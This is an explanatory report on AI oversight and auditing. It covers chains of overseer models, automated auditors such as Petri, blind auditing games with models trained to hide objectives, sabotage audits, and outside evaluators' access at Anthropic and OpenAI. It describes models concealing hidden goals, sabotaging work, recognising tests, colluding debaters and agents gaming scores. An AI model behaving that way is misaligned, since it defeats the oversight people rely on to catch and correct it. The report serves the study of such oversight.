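An overseer with an equal score succeeds 50% of the time. The rate is 9.1% for an overseer 400 points behind and 90.9% for one 400 points ahead.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They then measured the slope for each role in each game, meaning how many points of skill in that role a model gains for each point of general ability. If the slope is steeper for overseers than for their opponents, oversight gets easier as both sides improve.

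All the steps in a chain have to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step:

chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Engels and colleagues estimated that, against a system 400 general points above the first overseer, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the hidden-opponent game, 10.0% in the sabotage game and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. Debate's rate is higher mostly because debate is easier to win by chance. A random player almost never wins the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so the estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above chance.

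### Why extra steps help and then hurt

Suppose both slopes are 1, so each point of general ability adds one point in the game. The target system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the two are equally good at this game. The game therefore favours overseers, who would have a 400-point lead against a system of the same general ability.

With a single step, the overseer's lead exactly offsets the target's extra ability, so the overseer succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points above it in general ability and keeps a 200-point lead in the game.

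| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 300 points | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 8 | 350 points | 88.2% | 36.7% |

Adding a second step helps because it greatly raises the success rate at each step. Later steps raise it less and less, since the lead can never exceed 400 points and the success rate can never exceed 90.9%. Each added step is also another chance to fail, so with enough steps the whole chain's chance of success falls towards zero.

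If the oversight game favours neither side, adding even one step to a chain of overseers lowers the chance of success. An overseer then has no advantage over a system of equal general ability and is at a disadvantage against a stronger one. Across a 400-point gap, oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time in one step but only 5.8% in two. Dividing a large gap into smaller ones therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

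Even the best result in the table is poor for a safeguard. If people needed two successful chains in a row, one for each new generation of systems, a 57.7% chance of success would fall to 33%. The calculation also treats the steps as separate games, but in practice a dishonest system that passed the second step would become the overseer at the third and might approve its successor whatever that successor did.

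### Overseers with the same blind spots

The adviser and its critic may have learned from much of the same data. If neither has any record of the road, neither will raise it in the debate, however hard they compete.

An AI overseer that shares an adviser's weaknesses can miss many more of the adviser's faults. Suppose 10% of the adviser's plans have a serious fault, and the overseer usually misses one fault in five. At that rate, 2% of all plans get through with a fault. If shared weaknesses make it miss four in five of this adviser's faults, 8% get through, though its record with other advisers could still look excellent. Adding a second copy of the same overseer would do little, but adding a different overseer that also misses one fault in five, independently of the first, would cut the share from 2% to 0.4%.

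In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When a strong model learned from a weaker one's labels, much of the gain depended on the two having different knowledge. The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike.

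The last finding is the most worrying, because it suggests that overseers could become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. The choice of questions could partly explain it, since models that get the easy questions right can only get hard or badly worded ones wrong. Even so, a developer that uses its own model to check its own model should have to show that the two make different errors.

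Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of model judges support the same conclusion. When the panel's members were alike, a minority that started with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority that started with the wrong one, even if the correct minority was more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. However, no way of combining the judges, including in diverse panels, significantly improved the group's accuracy.

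AI systems with shared training can still help check each other's work. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment found real faults in AI-written papers, which suggests that a model may detect a mistake it would also have made. This helps more with visible mistakes than with missing facts, because the reviewer needs its own sources to identify what is missing.

Two debaters could also cooperate against the judge. Engels and colleagues assume in their calculation that they do not. Rewarding each debater for the other's loss discourages cooperation but may not prevent it if both systems pursue a goal other than that reward.

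### From 2025 models to later systems

Engels and colleagues ran most of their games between February and April 2025, and the strongest model they used was a version of ChatGPT-4o. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two models differed by more than 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore depend on the measured lines staying straight beyond that range. The researchers also tested only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for chains of steps from those.

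The opponents were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and a system that had learned deception in training might behave differently. The sabotage was often obvious to people, and the debates used only 20 questions from each of four sets. Neither 10% nor 51.7% is therefore a reliable forecast for any system in use today.

The slopes are more informative, though they could change too. In most of the debate tests, more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading a judge. In the sabotage game, more capable models gained more as attackers than as inspectors because they more often wrote sabotage that worked, not because the working sabotage was harder to detect. A developer could repeat these games with each new model and stop relying on a method once the overseers' advantage began to shrink.

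The researchers could count every failure in these tests because they had planted the sabotage and knew the right answers to the debate questions. Real oversight lacks this advantage, because when an overseer approves a flood plan with a hidden fault, the district records the check as successful.

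## Automated auditors and what they can detect

An automated auditor, an AI system that tests or investigates another, can avoid part of this problem by making up the situations itself. Suppose the river district suspects that its flood adviser leaves out risks when an official seems hurried. The auditor could invent a district, write flood records that mention the only road out of a village, and play an official who wants a summary within the hour. It could then repeat the test as an official with a month to spare. Because the auditor wrote the records, it can check whether each summary mentions the road, as a good one must.

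### How the tools work

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool that works in this way:

1. A researcher forms a hypothesis about how a model might misbehave and describes a situation that would test it.
2. An auditor model turns the description into a detailed test situation, with invented documents and software tools.
3. The auditor runs the test by playing the user and making up the tools' results. If one approach fails, it can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.
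4. A judge model picks out the important passages in the transcript and scores it on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user.
5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and revise their instructions.

These steps raise different factors of audit capacity, and each leaves something for people to do.

| Step | Factor it raises | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis | Very little | Think of what might go wrong |
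| Building the situation | Items per hour | Check that it is realistic |
| Running the test | Number of auditors, hours per auditor | Set limits on time and cost |
| Scoring | Items per hour, if the scores are right | Compare some scores with their own |
| Selecting findings | Items per hour of human reading | Decide what counts as a fault |

Automated auditors can save a lot of time. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building a test by hand, and later rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They also ran 111 instructions on 14 models with five different auditor models, which produced 7,770 conversations. At an hour each, one person would need almost four working years to read them all.

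Automation helps least with the first step. Anthropic found models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one a person had written. Newer models may do better, but in 2026 METR's staff were just as unimpressed by the evaluations models designed for them. If nobody at the district thinks to check for missing facts, Petri will probably not test for them.

People also have to interpret the findings. When placed in a fictional company with evidence of wrongdoing, several models tried to report it to outsiders. Models sometimes did the same when the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were responding to the whistleblowing storyline as well as to any harm.

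The scores are also somewhat inconsistent. When a judge model scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. One of the five judges, o4-mini, tended to give either the lowest or the highest score and underrated worrying transcripts. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not as absolute measurements, and recommends that people read a representative sample of the transcripts.

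Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) that Anthropic gave the project to a non-profit that evaluates AI in May. Version 3.0, released with the handover, connects Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic wants to produce such tests quickly because they go out of date when they end up in newer models' training data or when models become too capable for them to be useful.

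### A model with a hidden objective

An auditor that reports no fault may have missed one. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditor doesn't. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. They called the exercise a blind auditing game.

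The model's hidden objective was to please reward models, regardless of what people wanted. VentureBeat reports that the researchers taught a version of Claude that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to conceal the objective when anyone asked. The project took several months.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later repeated the work on an openly available model. They rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of the biases. After training, it exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

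In the original game, three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data. All three uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described such audits as a few days' work for a team.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. A team that can search training data may come across text that describes the fault, whereas a fault that nobody planted might leave no such text.

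One useful technique was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had learned not to reveal the objective in its own replies, but sometimes revealed it when writing as the user. The same technique almost never worked on the replication, so auditors can't rely on it.

### Agents that play the game

Later in 2025 Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested them on models with planted faults.

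| Agent's task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden objective in the auditing game | 13% of single investigations succeeded, 42% when many agents pooled their findings | Fixed on early hypotheses |
| Write a test for a named behaviour | In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it | Subtle or rare behaviours |
| Look for any worrying behaviour in hundreds of conversations | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours | People had to review many transcripts |

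The researchers had also used the game while developing the first agent, so even 42% may be an overestimate. All the human teams with comparable access had succeeded. But researchers can restart an agent as often as they like to measure whether a new tool helps it, which they can't do with people who already know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in an open model in four ways, and trained the resulting 56 models not to disclose them. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded about 37% of the time with conversation alone and more than 50% with the best tools. A run counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses.

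The agent easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every reply, such as flattery. It did much worse when the behaviour depended on the situation. One model gave Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic feedback and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic would see nothing odd. An AI flood adviser that misled only officials from small districts would be similarly hard to catch.

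Surprisingly, tools that reliably found evidence often failed to make the auditing agent more successful. It would use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation, or follow a false lead, or see the right evidence and not recognise it as the hidden behaviour. The agent examined more items with the tools, but it didn't always check more of them competently.

### Evidence lost in an average

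Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

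He classified all five models correctly and put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to do harm above 97%. The automated auditor's report and average scores had revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also left plain evidence, and one had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The judge model had nearly always flagged such transcripts individually, but the auditor lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

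Average scores hide rare events. If ten of 2,100 transcripts show clear sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2, the model's overall average is 2.04, which is indistinguishable from 2. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Even the harmless versions behaved more erratically than the Claude models Anthropic sells. If the harmless versions had behaved as well, the averages alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models. A person with the right transcript could also easily recognise the sabotaging models. Treutlein and colleagues have not yet tested models that only do slightly worse work than they could, whose transcripts might show a reader nothing wrong.

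### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests catch a fault only if the model misbehaves while the auditor is watching. Examining internal representations, the patterns of activity inside a model as it processes text, might reveal a fault earlier. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They infer roughly what each feature represents from the text that activates it.

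In the auditing game, researchers found features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even in response to harmless requests. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a single feature that was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended a film or urged people to vote, habits that seem unrelated from the outside. The same feature was also active on documents about the biases of reward models.

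However, the researchers already knew what connected the habits. In the original, untrained model, the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning would have been much less obvious to an outsider. The researchers could not say whether finding the feature would have helped a team that did not know the connection.

In AuditBench, internal evidence helped an auditor that did not know the answer. One of the 2026 models subtly opposed AI regulation when policy came up, and in some versions the agent never discovered this through conversation alone. The agent then received a list of the model's most active internal features across 50 ordinary prompts. Several concerned AI governance and regulation, so the agent guessed the model had unusual opinions on the subject and confirmed this with further questions.

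In this case, examining the model's internals produced a hypothesis, which automated auditors are otherwise poor at forming. Across all 56 models, however, the most successful tools only generated varied prompts and collected the replies. The tools that examined internals produced some strong leads and a lot of noise.

### Tests that a model may recognise

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that models can often tell when they are being tested, and that researchers then can't see how they behave in general. An add-on to Petri 3.0 makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and software that surround a model in actual use. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that could recognise an audit, and they describe this as an important gap.

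Auditors also rely on the reasoning that many models write before they answer. One saboteur's goal appeared in its reasoning, but such reasoning may become less informative. Treutlein and colleagues expect that it would be harder to get a model to state its intentions if it had been trained to hide them.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic altered models' reasoning on logic questions so that it pointed to the opposite answer. The easier the question, the more often the models ignored the altered reasoning. A worrying test result or a confession in the reasoning still deserves investigation, but finding neither is less reassuring than it appears.

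### Automated researchers that repair faults

Once auditors can measure a fault, other AI systems may be able to repair it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They never saw the test questions. As in the sandwiching experiments, a method's score on each test was the share of a gap it closed, here the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score.

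The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so an agent could not do well by excelling at one test and neglecting the others. For example, a method that closed 80%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three tests would have a geometric mean of 27%, although the ordinary average is 45%.

For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had not known about, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the check for side effects could miss a drop of around 11 points in general ability. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

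Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could revise theirs for two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, each partly due to chance. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The study is more convincing about cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while a human researcher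 cost $150, so a developer could afford many more attempts with agents.

The agents also needed a test score to improve, and people had chosen the tests. Chen and colleagues accept that the results may not carry over to faults that nobody can yet measure.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise that score, so the audit was no longer an independent check of its work.

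### Who audits the auditor?

Some of the agents in Chen and colleagues' study cheated, and the system that confirmed the cheating ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the 39 produced a result that the researchers reported. But the count includes only what Claude recognised as cheating. A second auditor could look for cases the first had missed, though someone would then have to check its work too.

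Researchers can test an automated auditor by planting faults in an AI system, so they don't need a second auditor to find out what the first one missed. But small tests give only a rough estimate of the auditor's success rate. An agent that finds 7 of 10 planted behaviours could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

A known success rate also helps people decide how much to trust a clean report. Suppose the district council thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser has a hidden objective. An auditor that finds such objectives 42% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing. The chance that the adviser has one falls only to about 6%:

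(0.10 × 0.58) ÷ (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

Even this assumes that the auditor is as good at finding natural faults as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their results depended strongly on how they had planted a behaviour. Their agent found behaviours that a model had learned from documents much more often than the same behaviours learned from example conversations. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble neither kind, and researchers can't plant a fault they haven't thought of. Tests on planted faults can therefore rule out a poor auditor, but they can't show how many natural faults a good one misses. If the auditor would find only 10% of natural hidden objectives, a clean report should lower the council's estimate of the chance that the model has one from 10% to 9%.

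Using models from different developers can reduce favouritism. When GPT-5 was Petri's judge, it rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Anthropic averaged its Petri results over auditors and judges from three companies, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

The remaining check is for people to read some transcripts themselves. If they read only those with the highest scores, they will find the judge's false alarms but not its misses, so they also need some transcripts chosen at random. They must also be able to recognise the fault. Anyone with the invented flood records can see that a summary left out the road, but even a hydrologist might not notice that a river forecast had been slightly weakened.

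## Outside auditors: access, independence and law

The people who read those transcripts usually work for the company that built the model. They know the model best, but their employer wants to sell it. Outsiders can't tell how thoroughly they checked or what they left out of the published account. The river district can test its flood adviser repeatedly and still not know how the developer trained it. An outside auditor can examine the developer's records on behalf of the district and everyone else who relies on the system.

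An outsider can also find that a company has reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but did not agree that Anthropic's evidence supported it. The staff survey Anthropic cited was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Someone who had read only Anthropic's report would have been right about this model but had no good way to judge the next one.

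### What an auditor needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that outside evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access and the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic is itself audited, but its list is sensible, and an audit can fail for lack of any one of the four.

Evaluators' expertise includes knowing how a test can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Independent evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money or their operations. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks access should extend to how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work. If evaluators aren't free to publish, their findings may reach only the company, which can ignore them.

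Access also includes time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four and had to narrow its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

It is hard to have all four at once. An auditor with deep access learns commercial secrets, so the company wants more control over what the auditor publishes. The people with the most expertise have usually worked at a leading laboratory or have friends there. Robin Bloomfield, the founder of a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that qualified assessors' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess.

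### Assurance levels

An audit report should tell readers how much confidence its finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels measure how thorough the audit was, not how safe the system is, so a dangerous system could receive an AAL-4 audit.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance. The auditor spends between a few weeks and a few months on a particular system with black-box access, which lets her send the model inputs and study its outputs but not examine its inner workings. She can test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off. She also sees some internal documents and interviews staff. She can then say whether she found serious problems in that system during that period, but much of her conclusion depends on the company having told her the truth.

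AAL-2 gives moderate assurance and covers the company's wider practices as well as one or more systems. It takes months and requires grey-box access, a partial view of the system's inner workings. Auditors also read unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use), interview people in several departments and monitor some activity continuously. They can then judge whether the company's practices match its claims while relying less on its word.

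AAL-3 and AAL-4 give progressively higher assurance that the company has not misled the auditor. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This matters most when a government or a rival must rely on the result and has no reason to trust the company.

### METR's place at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow development and offered embedded evaluators as a first step. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access.

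The team has six members. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them when the question is important enough.

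METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR so far the only one in the highest. Those in the middle tier can also publish without permission but see less. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers told that "independent evaluators" examined a model therefore need to know which tier those evaluators were in.

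### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a different task.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their own training and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

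METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would examine the company's monitoring.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of them. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

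The published terms for Apollo Research and Transluce can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Internal tools and staff, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions, and approved employees | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
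| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety cases | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR accepts no payment from any developer for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

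Under unusually strict rules, Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps to this, because an unfavourable document may also contain trade secrets.

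### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

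The messages matter because they could reveal problems that no report describes. An assessor who can see only the documents she requests has to know what to ask for. Employees can help because they know what the problems are. But if an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint might therefore reasonably decide to keep quiet.

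OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This answer has some merit. OpenAI did not have to let assessors in at all, and Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the two organisations intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

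But Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's September commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a later and weaker promise, without mentioning Altman's. On the published terms, he is right that the agreements fall short. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise next year, but it had not done so by November.

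### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed assessment of a developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It addresses whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up comes from using AI to do the research. This matters for audit capacity because, if progress doubled in speed, people would have half as long to check each new model.

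METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, estimating how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the number of staff, the amount of code staff produced and internal surveys. It met often with two Anthropic specialists in measuring the speed-up.

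METR's main measurement uses an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have needed almost two years to make the progress it made in one. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19.

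The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one method of analysis. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

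METR combined this measurement with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the index may overstate progress in work that needs judgement.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The interviews support a large effect, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated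 these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person can work much faster without speeding up the whole company by the same amount.

### A finding without most of its evidence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow further progress. Readers can still see METR's conclusion that it found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but they can't check it, and METR itself says it is not confident in that conclusion.

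Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR is worried about. This is a good reason to keep some details from competitors. But the same details are valuable to Anthropic, which gives it a second motive to withhold them, and no outsider can tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

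The finding is still useful despite the redactions, because METR could say where they affected its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The benchmark argument is public, so others can criticise it, but anyone who wants more confidence than it provides has to trust METR. Even METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, which is where a second opinion would help most.

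Some redactions may be unavoidable, but a report can get a second opinion without being published in full. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce requires the complete report to go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government office or a second auditor bound to secrecy would be a more independent reader. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full METR report by subpoena.

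The assessment began before METR's embedded work at Anthropic, and McCandlish describes the two as separate. The narrower redaction rights announced in October may therefore let METR publish more next time. But Anthropic says that information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive, and much of the evidence about acceleration is of this kind.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its best estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was probably true,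 but it left out how close the estimate was to two, which nobody could have noticed without access to both versions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic had invited the review but could not stop METR from publishing this conclusion, which is reasonable evidence that the arrangement allows unwelcome findings.

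### Conflicts of interest

Auditors can depend on a company even if it pays them nothing. METR has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also works from a research centre that hosts some AI laboratory staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, though disclosure doesn't remove the incentive.

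In September Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, although Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools. A critical report from Accenture could reduce demand for products it helps to sell. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict of interest. Goodfire may have had a different kind of conflict, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined.

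There is good experimental evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For plants in the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Deception in an AI model is also much harder to measure than pollution, so a lenient auditor of AI would be harder to catch.

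### What the law requires

In the White House accord of 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms, and there is no legal penalty for doing little. The accord is loose enough that the OpenAI agreements may well satisfy it.

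NPR reported after the signing that no law required outside evaluations, but SB 315 in Illinois mandates audits. A mandate strengthens auditors' bargaining position because a developer can no longer avoid a demanding auditor by going without an audit. If the developer can choose its auditor, however, it can still look for a more lenient one.

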